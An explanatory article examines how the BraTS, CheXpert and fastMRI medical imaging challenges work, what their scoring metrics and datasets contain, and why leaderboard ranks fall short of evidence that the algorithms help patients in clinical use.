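# The limits of BraTS, CheXpert and fastMRI as clinical evaluations of medical imaging AI

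## How imaging challenges work and what BraTS, CheXpert and fastMRI contain

A medical imaging challenge is a public competition that scores algorithms on the same task and data, under the same rules. The organisers gather scans from one or more hospitals and have experts supply the answers, called the reference standard. They release most of the scans with their answers for training and withhold the answers to the rest. Research groups build algorithms, and the organisers score each one on the scans whose answers were withheld and publish a ranking, called the leaderboard. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), written by the organisers of one such challenge, states that these competitions have become the standard way to compare algorithms for medical images.

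BraTS (Brain Tumor Segmentation) has run since 2012. Its entrants write programs that segment brain tumours on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, which means marking the points of the image that belong to the tumour. CheXpert, which a Stanford University group opened in 2019, tested programs for finding signs of disease on chest X-rays. fastMRI, a joint project of Facebook and New York University (NYU), concerns an earlier step, computing the MRI image from the scanner's raw measurements. The project aims to use fewer measurements so that patients spend less time in the scanner.

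A program ranks high on one of these leaderboards by doing well on a particular set of images. People usually want to know whether it would help patients. Inferring that from its rank takes several steps, and how well supported each step is depends on what the challenge contains.

### One entry from start to finish

*Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an entry to a recent BraTS challenge. Entrants to BraTS-GoAT (Generalizability Across Tumors) must outline several kinds of brain tumour with one method. The organisers supplied 1,351 labelled training cases from adults with glioma (a tumour that arises in the brain tissue itself), meningioma (one that grows from the membranes around the brain) or metastases (tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere). Each scan came with a map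 showing which part of the tumour, if any, each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) belongs to.

The team used nnU-Net, a segmentation package that configures itself to each dataset. They divided the cases into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. Each network took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. They averaged the five outputs to get the final prediction. Combined models like this, called ensembles, are common near the top of leaderboards.

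Entrants then received the images for 451 validation cases, but not the answers. These cases included gliomas from patients in sub-Saharan Africa and tumours in children, two groups absent from the labelled training cases. The organisers did not disclose which case belonged to which group. The team ran its program on its own computer, uploaded an outline for each case, and got scores back from the organisers' server.

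The main score was the Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap. If A is the set of voxels in the reference outline and B the set in the program's outline, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars mean "number of voxels in" and A ∩ B is the part the two outlines share. Suppose the expert marks 10 voxels, the program marks 8, and 6 of them coincide. Dice is then 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that never touch score 0. When a patient has none of the tissue in question and the program correctly marks none, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so organisers need a separate rule for such patients.

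Kirscher and colleagues got average Dice scores of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.89 for the three tumour regions that BraTS uses. The organisers also rank entries by normalised surface Dice, the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lies within a set distance of each other. One of the team's networks averaged 0.906 on held-out training cases but 0.831 on the validation cases, so the team's own score would have been a poor guide to the official one. The drop has several possible causes, including the different mix of patients and perhaps a different way of computing the score.

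Entrants may upload to the validation server repeatedly and learn from the scores. Kirscher's team tried five configurations and chose among them afterwards. In *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations*, Zan Grande, Alves and colleagues (2026) used their own model to label some of the 1,138 unlabelled scans that the organisers also supplied. They tried four amounts of this extra data and kept the one that did best on the validation set. The rules allow this, but a team that tries many versions will tend to keep one that happens to suit the 451 validation cases, so its validation score will slightly overstate how well it performs on other cases.

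A further stage therefore uses a hidden test set, made up of scored cases that competitors cannot see at all. Each team packs its program and everything it needs into a container, a sealed software package that runs the same way on any machine, and sends it to the organisers, who run it themselves. The organisers' 2025 rules, set out in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges* (2025), allow two submissions at this stage. Before ranking the entries, the organisers run permutation tests, which shuffle the competing programs' scores many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. They announce the top three teams at MICCAI, a yearly conference on medical image computing.

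According to *Automated Glioblastoma Segmentation Based on a Multiparametric Structured Unsupervised Classification*, BraTS entrants in 2013 still uploaded finished outlines to a web page, and 11 of the 21 patients in that year's leaderboard set had already been in the 2012 test set. fastMRI also took finished results instead of code. Competitors who upload results have the test inputs, so the organisers have to rely on short deadlines and resubmission limits to keep them from tuning to those inputs.

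### BraTS

Outlining a brain tumour by hand is slow, and experts disagree about where its edge is. The founders of BraTS wanted a common dataset for comparing programs that might do this for surgical planning, radiotherapy and tracking tumour growth. In *Advancing Precision*, a review of the BraTS datasets, Bonato, Nanni and Bertoldo (2025) count only 30 real patients in the training set of the first edition, in 2012. Of these, 20 had high-grade gliomas and 10 had low-grade gliomas. The training set also included 50 simulated patients, and the test set had 15 real patients and 15 simulated ones.

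For each patient, a program receives four MRI sequences, which are images of the same head taken with different scanner settings. A T1-weighted image shows the anatomy. A second T1-weighted image, taken after an injection of contrast agent, is brighter where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, as happens in active tumour. A T2-weighted image highlights fluid and swelling. The fourth, FLAIR, suppresses the signal from the fluid that normally surrounds the brain, which makes the swelling around a tumour easier to see.

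The organisers process the scans before release, so entrants' programs receive cleaner images than a scanner produces. In current editions, they align each patient's four images with one another and with a standard anatomical template, resample them to one-millimetre cubic voxels, and remove the skull. For the 2025 glioma task, they also selected the sequences with the best image quality available at the hospital for each patient.

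The required output is a map of tissue types. The 2012 annotators began with two, swelling and core, but the organisers found this too coarse and had the cases marked again with four. The 2026 generalizability task uses three: enhancing tumour (the part that lights up with contrast agent), the dead or non-enhancing core, and the swollen or invaded tissue around them. Scoring does not use these tissue types directly. It uses three regions nested inside one another:

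- enhancing tumour, on its own;
- tumour core, which is enhancing tumour plus the dead or non-enhancing part;
- whole tumour, which is the core plus the surrounding swollen or invaded tissue.

A tumour with 5 ml of enhancing tissue, 3 ml of dead core and 20 ml of swelling thus has regions of 5, 8 and 28 ml. Because the regions are nested, a program that labels an enhancing voxel as swelling loses credit in two of them, but it loses credit in only one if it labels the voxel as dead core.

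The BraTS organisers counted 10 teams in 2012, 19 in 2016, 78 in 2020 and more than 1,000 in 2021, when two American radiology societies joined as partners. From 2017 to 2020, entrants could also try to predict how long patients would survive, and in 2021 they could try to predict whether a tumour carried a particular chemical change in its DNA. In 2023 BraTS became a group of challenges, with separate data for metastases, meningiomas, children's tumours and patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and with tasks such as generating a missing MRI sequence.

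BraTS 2025 had 12 tasks. Seven were segmentation tasks, and the others included filling in missing parts of an image (inpainting), classifying tissue in microscope images, and predicting how a tumour would respond to treatment. The organisers planned 4,000 cases for the adult glioma task alone: 2,800 for training, 400 for validation and 800 for testing. The 2026 edition is narrower. BrainWorks, the workshop that hosts it, lists five challenges: segmentation of metastases, segmentation of children's tumours, generalizability across tumours, pathology, and inpainting. Because the tasks differ and change between editions, a BraTS score means very little without the year and the task.

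### CheXpert

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built CheXpert because they thought chest X-ray research lacked a large dataset with a strong reference standard and scores from human experts on the same cases. It contains 224,316 radiographs (X-ray images) of 65,240 patients, all from Stanford Hospital and taken between October 2002 and July 2017. A rule-based program extracted the training labels, which cover 14 observations, from the written reports. Radiologists labeled the validation and test sets by looking at the images themselves. The validation set has 200 studies and the test set has 500, each from a different patient. A study is one examination, which may contain a frontal and a side view.

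A model takes the X-rays of one study and returns a probability for each observation. Only five of the 14 counted for the competition:

- atelectasis, partial collapse of the lung;
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart;
- consolidation, air spaces filled with fluid or other material;
- oedema, fluid in the lung tissue;
- pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall.

CheXpert's organisers chose the observations used to rank models because they were clinically important and common enough to score. Other observations, including fractures, lung lesions and pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), did not affect a model's rank.

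Scoring such a model starts from two older measures. Both need a threshold, a probability above which the model's output counts as "disease present".

Sensitivity = diseased cases flagged / all diseased cases

Specificity = healthy cases not flagged / all healthy cases

If 20 of 100 patients have an effusion, and a model flags 16 of them along with 8 of the 80 patients without one, its sensitivity is 16/20, or 0.80, and its specificity is 72/80, or 0.90. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient catches more effusions but also produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

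There is an easier way to think of this area. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

AUC = (pairs in which the diseased case scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case

If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

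The CheXpert test also compared models with radiologists. Eight radiologists read all 500 studies. The majority vote of five of them became the reference standard, and the other three were compared with the models. A radiologist who answers yes or no for each finding has one sensitivity and one specificity per finding, which give a single point on the ROC plot. If that point falls below the model's curve, the model can match the radiologist's specificity and have higher sensitivity at some threshold. The leaderboard showed the number of radiologists who fell below the curve, averaged over the five findings, beside the AUC.

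Stanford's baseline, from January 2019, had an AUC of 0.907 and beat an average of 1.8 of the 3 radiologists. The best entry, from August 2020, had an AUC of 0.930 and beat an average of 2.8. Stanford ML Group, which ran the competition, has since closed it and put the test labels online. The latest leaderboard entry dates from 2 November 2022. Researchers can still report results on the CheXpert test set, but they now have access to the labels and calculate their scores without a third party.

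### fastMRI

The partners released the first fastMRI data in November 2018, with the aim of making MRI scans up to ten times faster (Facebook, *New fastMRI open source AI research tools*). *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) presented the dataset and its benchmarks. Unlike most collections of medical images, the dataset contains the scanner's raw measurements, recorded before any image was reconstructed.

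An MRI scanner measures how much of the signal comes from broad, slow variations across the body and how much from fine, rapid ones, rather than recording an image point by point. This is somewhat like breaking a chord into low and high notes. The table of measurements is called k-space, and a standard calculation, the Fourier transform, turns it into an image. The centre of k-space holds the broad shapes and contrast, while the outer parts hold edges and small details. The scanner fills k-space line by line at a rate fixed by its hardware, so shortening the scan requires collecting fewer lines, which is called undersampling. The image must then be computed from incomplete data. Computing an image from raw measurements, complete or not, is called reconstruction.

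Parallel imaging and compressed sensing could reconstruct images from incomplete scans before machine learning was used. Modern scanners have several receiver coils around the body, each recording a slightly different version of the same signal, and parallel imaging uses the overlap between them. Compressed sensing needs fewer measurements because most images are compressible. Entrants to fastMRI used neural networks that learn from thousands of complete scans how to fill in the missing data.

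Every patient in the fastMRI dataset had a full scan, and the organisers deleted lines of data afterwards. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) explains that if they had used a separate short scan, the patient might have moved or the scanner's calibration might have changed, and nobody could say which differences came from the algorithm. At fourfold acceleration, a quarter of the lines remain. According to *An Adaptive Intelligence Algorithm for Undersampled Knee MRI Reconstruction* (2020), a participant's account, the organisers always kept the central 8% of lines at fourfold acceleration and the central 4% at eightfold. Out of 400 lines, a fourfold entry would therefore have 100 to work with, the 32 in the middle and 68 scattered over the rest.

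The 2019 fastMRI challenge used 1,594 consecutive clinical knee scans from NYU, with 973 for training, 199 for validation and the other 422 split between separate test and final challenge sets. Two of the three tracks used data from multiple coils, one at fourfold and the other at eightfold acceleration. The third used an artificial single-coil version at fourfold, which the organisers added to attract computer scientists new to MRI. They did not expect clinically acceptable images at eightfold and included that track to see how methods fail. The final cases were available for 14 days, and each team could submit once per track. Eight groups entered the two multi-coil tracks and 17 entered the single-coil track, for a total of 33 submissions.

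Entrants submitted images, and the organisers scored each one by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the image made from the complete data. SSIM compares two images in small patches. It measures how closely each pair of patches matches in average brightness, contrast (how widely the brightness varies within the patch) and structure (whether light and dark fall in the same places), and combines the three into one number. The image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

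A four-pixel example shows how the three parts affect the score. The true patch has brightness values 10, 20, 10, 20. A reconstruction of 12, 22, 12, 22 has the same contrast and pattern but is slightly too bright, so it scores close to 1. A reconstruction of 15, 15, 15, 15 has the right average but no contrast, so it scores near 0. A reconstruction of 20, 10, 20, 10 has the right average and contrast, but light and dark are swapped, so its score is negative.

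In each track, the four entries with the highest SSIM went to seven radiologists, who ranked them for overall image quality. The average of their rankings decided the winner. Entries with lower SSIM never reached the radiologists, however well they showed disease. The original data also lacked expert markings of disease that could have been used for an automatic check. *fastMRI+* (2021) later added these, with 16,154 boxes around abnormalities in the knee scans and 7,570 in the brain scans.

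The brain scans were added for the second challenge. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, describe 6,970 scans from NYU's Siemens machines and 329 more from GE and Philips scanners. The organisers dropped the single-coil track, which they considered too far from practice, and asked the radiologists to rank images by how well they showed the pathology instead of by overall quality. After the competition they kept a public leaderboard that accepted submissions from research groups at any time. It is unclear whether the leaderboard still scores submissions in late 2026. The data remain available on application, and NYU's *fastMRI Dataset* page now also offers raw data from 300 breast examinations.

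### Where the label "single-dataset" fits

Challenge results are often criticised for coming from a single dataset, and the criticism is fair for both CheXpert and the 2019 fastMRI challenge. One hospital supplied all of CheXpert's training, validation and test images. Stanford released CheXpert together with MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 371,920 X-rays from a Boston hospital, labelled by the same program, but leaderboard scores did not include it. The 2019 fastMRI challenge used data from one institution and one scanner manufacturer, and Muckley and colleagues concede that participants often complained about this.

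The fastMRI organizers responded in 2020 with a Transfer track, in which teams could train only on Siemens data and then had to reconstruct GE and Philips scans. This only partly solved the problem. The GE scans still came from NYU. The Philips scans came from other sites but were of volunteers, so the radiologists had to judge small age-related changes instead of disease.

BraTS, by contrast, has long used scans from several institutions. Contributors to the 2025 glioma task include hospitals in San Francisco, San Diego, Indiana and Philadelphia, and scanning protocols differ between them and even within them. The choice of hospitals is open to criticism, as is the heavy processing that makes their scans alike.

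### From a score to a clinical claim

A company might cite a high BraTS rank as evidence that its software improves the care of people with brain tumours. That inference holds only if six things are true.

1. The task is the right one. A program in the BraTS glioma challenge gets four sequences from one point in time and no medical history, and all the patients have a diagnosis already. Its score says nothing about finding tumours in people who may not have one.
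2. The reference answers are sound. An algorithm that agrees with a wrong outline gets full marks for it.
3. The metric tracks something that matters to the patient. Two outlines with the same Dice score can go wrong in different places, and a surgeon may care a great deal about which.
4. The ranking is reliable, so that another sample of similar patients would put the algorithms in much the same order. The ten best CheXpert entries lie within 0.003 AUC of each other, on 500 studies.
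5. The performance carries over to hospitals that supplied no training data, with their own scanners and their own patients.
6. Using the software does some good. A doctor who has its output must decide better or faster than one who does not, and the patient must be better off for it.

The claim holds only if all six points are true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, all six would be true only about half the time. The challenges also provide evidence on different points. BraTS offers some on the fifth, because it pools data from several hospitals and its generalizability task adds kinds of patient missing from the labelled training data. In fastMRI, radiologists review the finalists, which gives some evidence on the third. CheXpert made it possible to compare a model with individual radiologists on the same images, although those radiologists were labelling images for a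 study, not treating patients. None of the three leaderboards offers evidence on the sixth point, because no doctor used an entrant's output to care for a patient.

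## Which tasks, scans and countries challenges cover

The first of the six conditions is that the challenge sets the right task. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) is a broad survey of which tasks organisers choose and whose scans they use. Groups that run and host challenges helped start the survey, and co-author Spyridon Bakas advises the workshop that hosts BraTS, so the criticism comes from inside the field. The team posted the survey in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026.

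### A survey of 458 tasks

The team tried to find every biomedical imaging challenge held between 2018 and 2023. They searched three websites that host challenges (Grand Challenge, DREAM Challenges and Kaggle) and the sites of the main conferences, and ended up with 249 challenges containing 458 tasks. (The paper's methods section gives 241 challenges.) They counted any part of a challenge with its own leaderboard as a task. Two people independently filled in the same form for each challenge, recording details such as the dataset's size, countries of origin and licence, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The team relied on public websites and papers, so the organisers may have known but not published some of the information recorded as missing.

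Most challenges are small. The median challenge has one task, and the median dataset comes from one centre. The median training set has 288 cases and the median test set 102. CheXpert and the 2019 fastMRI challenge also have a single source each, but are much larger than usual. BraTS is unusual in both its size and its number of hospitals.

BraTS is a very typical challenge in its subject, the segmentation of brain tumors on MRI. Segmentation makes up 39% of challenge tasks, more than any other type. MRI is the most common of the 19 kinds of imaging, and brain tasks are the most common by body part.

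Reinke and colleagues compared MRI's popularity in challenges with its clinical use, based on 2016 US figures for older adults: 139 MRI scans, 428 CT scans and 495 ultrasound examinations per 1,000 people per year. MRI makes up 13.1% of these examinations but 58.0% of the challenge tasks that use one of the three, a share 4.4 times as high. The same ratio is 0.86 for CT, which is close to even, and 0.16 for ultrasound. The comparison leaves out X-rays, so it doesn't apply to CheXpert. The clinical figures also come from one rich country, and the mismatch is probably worse for countries where few hospitals can afford an MRI scanner.

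The United States supplied data for 70% of tasks. By continent, the survey compares challenge data with world population:

| Continent | Share of world population | Share in challenges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% | 15.9 |
| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% | 7.9 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.4 |
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% | 0.48 |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% | 0.06 |

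The challenge shares add up to 184% because one task can use data from several places, so every ratio is about 1.8 times too high. When the shares are scaled to total 100%, North America's is still about nine times its share of world population, and Africa's is about a thirtieth of its share of world population. Population is only a rough basis for comparison, since it includes people who don't get scans.

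Whether a score applies to a particular clinic depends on who the test patients were, and organisers often leave that out. They give a breakdown by sex for only 30% of tasks. They give a sufficiently detailed age distribution for 5%, and partial age data, such as the average, for another 26%. Scanner details are missing for 43% of tasks, and clinical information such as diagnosis or earlier treatment is missing for 40%. For 49%, the organisers do not explain how they selected the cases. This may be the most serious gap, because if they dropped blurred scans or doubtful cases, the scores will be higher than a hospital would see, and readers have no way of finding out. The BraTS organisers do disclose that they picked the best available sequences for the 2025 glioma task.

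Reinke and colleagues also checked whether other people may legally reuse the data. Only 20% of tasks had no obvious problem with access or licensing. For 38%, they saw signs of possible non-compliance, such as different licences for the same dataset on the website and in the paper. For 8%, a licence exists but the data are no longer available. Access matters for evaluation because a hospital needs the data to repeat the test.

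The survey stops at 2023, and some newer challenges are broader. ISLES'26, a stroke challenge, has about 2,000 scans from more than 60 centres. FOMO26 sets seven brain MRI tasks, one of them on clinical scans from Denmark and India. Knowing whether these two are typical would require a count of the challenges held after 2023.

### Why easily measured tasks are so common

Reinke and colleagues suspect that organisers often pick problems that are practical to measure over those that matter most to patients. Their data do not show why, because they recorded what challenges contain and not how organisers chose it. But the cost of obtaining correct answers to score algorithms against probably explains much of it.

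fastMRI needs no separate labelling because the complete scan is the answer. CheXpert's training labels came from reports that radiologists had already written. BraTS tumour outlines take hours of expert time, but experts can draw them long after the scan. To answer a question such as whether a treatment worked, organisers have to follow patients for months or years and then link the scans to their medical records, which also raises privacy problems.

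BraTS used to include a task of this kind, survival prediction, which *A Review of U-Net Based Deep Learning Frameworks* describes as clinically valuable. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition includes it.

Cost alone does not explain the choice of tasks, though. Segmentation is more common than marking an entire image as "disease" or "no disease", even though outlining the disease costs much more. One likely reason is that each outlined scan provides a lot of training data. A BraTS volume measures 240 × 240 × 155 voxels, so an expert who outlines one tumour labels nearly nine million voxels, while a yes-or-no label supplies one answer per patient. A few hundred patients can therefore be enough to train a segmentation program.

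Organisers also design challenges around the data they can get. Gallbladder removal is so common that a hospital can quickly collect many videos of it, whereas finding as many patients with a rare disease may take years. Reinke and colleagues think there are so many brain tasks because researchers already had large open collections of brain scans, rather than because of how much illness brain disease causes.

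Scoring also affects which tasks challenges cover. A server can compare two outlines with a formula in seconds, but to score a program's radiology report, someone has to decide whether a differently worded sentence means the same thing and whether an omission could hurt the patient.

The most common task in challenges is outlining structures, which doctors seldom do by hand in routine care. The outlines are mostly a step towards something else, such as measuring a tumour's volume or planning treatment. Challenges can still be useful, and Reinke and colleagues cite a mammography challenge, which later led to a product, as a benchmark that helped bring imaging AI into clinical use.

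### What the challenges score and what doctors ask

For most of its history, BraTS scored one scan per glioma patient, taken before surgery. The 2021 edition still used only preoperative baseline scans, according to the organisers' web page, *RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2021* (University of Pennsylvania, 2021). Doctors treating a brain tumour spend much more of their time on the care that follows this scan. The patient has surgery, radiotherapy or drugs and then a series of follow-up scans, when doctors need to know whether the tumour has grown since the last scan rather than where it is.

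Scans taken after surgery can show the cavity it leaves, and treatment can cause swelling and bright areas that resemble tumour. Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, had three scans for each of 40 patients from a Spanish hospital but used only those from before surgery, because their models had not been trained on images with surgical cavities.

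Even a program that handles treated brains well on single scans may do badly at follow-up. If a tumour grows from 20 to 22 ml and the program's volumes can be off by 10% either way, the program might measure 22 ml on the first scan and 19.8 ml on the second, so the tumour would appear to shrink. The BraTS segmentation scores do not apply the formal criteria doctors use to judge whether a tumour is responding to treatment.

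BraTS also gives programs more consistent input than a clinic would. *Adaptable Segmentation Pipeline for Diverse Brain Tumors with Radiomic-Guided Subtyping* (Capellán-Martín, Parida et al., 2025) describes entries to four of the 2025 tasks. In three of them, every case had all four MRI sequences. In the fourth, on radiotherapy for meningioma, every case had only the contrast-enhanced sequence. In a clinic, a sequence may be missing or unusable because the patient moved, could not have the contrast agent, or was scanned at a hospital that skips it. From 2023 BraTS had a separate task in which programs generate a missing sequence, but the segmentation rankings do not show which programs segment tumors best when one is missing.

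Scores also vary with the kind of tumour. Capellán-Martín and colleagues adapted one pipeline to each task, and on the hidden test sets its average whole-tumour Dice was 0.92 for children's tumours, 0.87 for meningiomas before surgery and 0.56 for metastases. Each tumour is scored separately, so a program can fail several times on a patient with several small metastases. A hospital that mostly treats metastases would learn little from the first two scores.

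CheXpert's task is further from radiologists' work. A model receives the X-rays from one examination and returns probabilities, only five of which count towards the ranking. A radiologist usually knows why the patient came, can open earlier X-rays, and can report any finding. The image alone often cannot show whether a consolidation is pus, blood or a tumour, but a fever makes pneumonia more likely. A shadow that has looked the same for five years is much less worrying than one that was absent last month. Lung lesions and pneumothorax don't count towards the ranking, so a model could top the leaderboard while missing every example of both.

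In the fastMRI challenge, radiologists ranked images instead of diagnosing patients from them. A hospital considering shorter knee scans wants to know whether its radiologists would miss more tears. Finding out would require radiologists to diagnose the same patients from both the fast and the complete images, without knowing which were which. The 2020 instruction to rank images by how well they showed the pathology came closer to addressing this question, but a radiologist can rank four images correctly and still be unable to make the diagnosis from the best one. The challenge also could not measure how much time patients would save, since they all had full scans.

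### Two meanings of "multi-modal"

Critics often complain that imaging challenges are not multi-modal, but whether they are right depends on how they define the term. Imaging researchers have long used it for several kinds of scan of the same patient. In recent AI research, it more often means images combined with text, laboratory results or medical records.

BraTS is multi-modal in the older sense of combining different types of scan, but only modestly, since all four of its sequences are MRI. HECKTOR, a challenge on head and neck cancer, uses both CT, which shows anatomy, and PET, which shows how active the tissue is. Its 2026 edition also combines tumour outlining, staging and outcome prediction in one pipeline. Programs in BraTS segmentation don't receive notes, age or treatment history, so the task isn't multi-modal in the newer sense of combining scans with clinical information.

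CheXpert's competition was not multi-modal in either sense. Each X-ray had a written report, but models could not be given it at test time because it contained the answers. The referral note, which gives the reason for the X-ray, would have been a fair input. fastMRI is not multi-modal in either sense either, since entrants reconstruct each scan from that scan's own measurements.

Some of this may change, since the 2026 form for proposing a challenge to MICCAI lists comparing baseline and follow-up CT scans and generating a full radiology report among its possible topics. However, a program that generates reports produces text as output, and could still be working without the patient's history as input.

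### The case for narrow tasks, and what BraTS has added

Organisers have a good reason to keep a task narrow. If one program could use earlier scans and doctors' notes and another could not, a gap between their scores might come from the extra information instead of the algorithm. The fastMRI organisers simulated their short scans for a similar reason. But splitting a challenge into many tasks leaves fewer entrants for each. *Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2026) reports that only nine teams qualified for a ranking in the first African BraTS challenge, in 2023, and six in 2024.

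This is a sound defence of narrow tasks for comparing algorithms. It does not justify inferring from the ranking that patients will benefit, because doctors use the information that the organisers withhold for fairness.

The BraTS organisers have also widened the challenge and describe the 12 tasks of the *MICCAI 2025 Lighthouse Challenge* as a response to actual clinical needs. Four of the changes partly address the criticisms, although most of these four came before 2025.

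BraTS added treated gliomas in 2024, with data that Bonato and colleagues trace to seven institutions in the United States and Germany, and its 2025 metastasis task also included treated patients. Developers can now train programs to recognize surgical cavities. The programs still outline one scan at a time, so the ranking does not show how well they measure change between scans.

The 2025 edition also had a task on predicting how a tumour would respond during therapy, which is much closer to what an oncologist wants to know. BrainWorks does not list that task for 2026.

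BraTS has included microscope images of tumour tissue since 2023 and still does in 2026. Pathologists use such images as evidence, but BraTS puts them in a separate challenge, so its segmentation tasks do not test whether a program can combine them with MRI scans.

The fourth addition, a cohort from sub-Saharan Africa, began in 2023 and addresses the most lopsided figure in the survey.

### African patients in BraTS

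Adewole and colleagues used scans from 115 adults with glioma for the 2023 and 2024 challenges. The public release covers 146 patients, 51 of whom have tumours other than glioma. The label "sub-Saharan" is rather broad, because University of Zurich's *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI* (2026) places all 115 patients at seven imaging centres in Nigeria, though Bonato and colleagues mention new contributors from Tanzania and Ghana in 2024.

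Kaşkaya and Şen compared the 95 gliomas in the public release with 24 cases from BraTS 2020. The African hospitals used 1.5-tesla scanners and took slices 3 to 5 mm thick, while the BraTS 2020 hospitals used both 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scanners. The median tumour volume, including swelling, was 163 ml in the African cases and 100 ml in the BraTS 2020 cases, and the African tumours stood out less from normal brain on FLAIR. Nobody had confirmed the African diagnoses from tissue, and the patients' age and sex are unreported, so the cohort shares some of the documentation gaps of the challenges in the survey.

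In *Bridging the Gap*, Amod, Smith and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a leading entry from BraTS 2022 and trained it on 1,251 of the usual BraTS cases. They tested it on another 219 of those cases and on 15 African patients. The average Dice score over the three tumour regions was 0.80 in both groups, but the score in the African patients was lower for the whole tumour (0.75 against 0.80) and higher for enhancing tumour (0.83 against 0.78).

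Tumour size may explain part of this. In their 2026 entry, Kirscher and colleagues found that the worst-scoring tenth of cases had a median of 1 ml of enhancing tumour, compared with 19 ml in the rest. The African tumours in Kaşkaya and Şen's comparison had about twice as much enhancing tissue as the older BraTS cases, so Dice would tend to favour them. Swelling counts only towards the whole-tumour score, and Amod and colleagues think the model did poorly at the edges of the swelling because it had not been trained on scans of such low quality. Larger tumours can raise the average score while poorer images lower it, so an unchanged average is weak evidence that a program works equally well in both places.

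Amod and colleagues then trained the model further on 60 African cases. Its Dice score rose from 0.75 to 0.91 for whole tumour, but fell from 0.82 to 0.80 for tumour core and from 0.83 to 0.76 for enhancing tumour. Without one unusual case, the enhancing tumour score would have been 0.04 higher. Training on the 60 African cases alone gave an average Dice of 0.59, so the large foreign dataset still helped. The retrained model came second in the 2023 African challenge, which used 20 hidden test patients.

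The review *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* puts the loss on African scans at 3–5% for models trained mostly on North American and European data. The loss also depends on how the program works, so no single figure fits every program. Kaşkaya and Şen tested a system in which one model draws a box around the tumour on each slice and a second model outlines the tumour inside it. Replacing the first model's boxes with perfect ones taken from the reference answers raised the whole-tumour Dice by 0.006 in the older BraTS cases, 0.018 in the Spanish patients and 0.091 in the African patients. The extra loss in the African patients came mainly from slices where the first model had drawn no box, which left the second model with nothing to outline.

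Results have improved since the first African challenge. Adewole and colleagues report that the six best methods of 2024 had Dice scores 9.4% higher than those of 2023. The dataset also grew, so better algorithms may not explain all of the gain. *How We Won BraTS-SSA 2025* (2025) reports a Dice score of 0.86 for the next year's winning entry but still calls accurate segmentation in such settings an open problem.

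BraTS 2026 has no separate African challenge. African patients are now included in the generalizability task's validation set, which does not label cases by patient group, so Kirscher's team could not tell whether its lower score there came from African patients, from children or from all groups. The organisers know each case's group, so they could publish a separate score for each group.

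## How the reference answers are made and how often they are wrong

Errors in the reference answers limit how well an algorithm can score, so the second condition is a sound reference standard. fastMRI uses the complete scan as its reference, but CheXpert and BraTS rely on expert judgement, which their organisers collected in very different ways.

### From a written report to a training label

Irvin and colleagues used a program, usually called the CheXpert labeller, to extract CheXpert's training labels from radiologists' reports. It uses only the "impression", the part of the report that summarises the main findings, and works in three stages.

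1. It searches the text for mentions of the observations, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled. "Infection", for example, counts as a mention of pneumonia.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain by applying rules to the grammar of the sentence. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. A single positive mention makes the label positive. Without one, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if there is only a negative mention the label is negative. An observation that the report never mentions gets a blank.

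One report in the dataset describes a net-like pattern in the lungs that "can be seen with an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change", and no consolidation. The labeller marks lung opacity as positive because of the pattern. It marks pneumonia as uncertain because "or" introduces another explanation, and consolidation as negative because of the "no". It leaves oedema and atelectasis blank because the report doesn't mention them.

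The labeller has to check for some expressions of doubt before it checks for negation, because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains "exclude", which normally signals a negative.

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeller on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled from the text. They used the F1 score, which applies the Dice formula to cases instead of voxels. It is twice the number of cases that both the labeller and the radiologists mark, divided by the total number of marks. The labeller scored 0.97 for finding mentions, 0.95 for recognising negatives and 0.85 for recognising uncertainty. It did worse on some findings, scoring 0.75 for negated pneumonia. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows an error of this kind in a report from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. The radiologist had found no consolidation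 to suggest pneumonia, but the labeller marked pneumonia as present.

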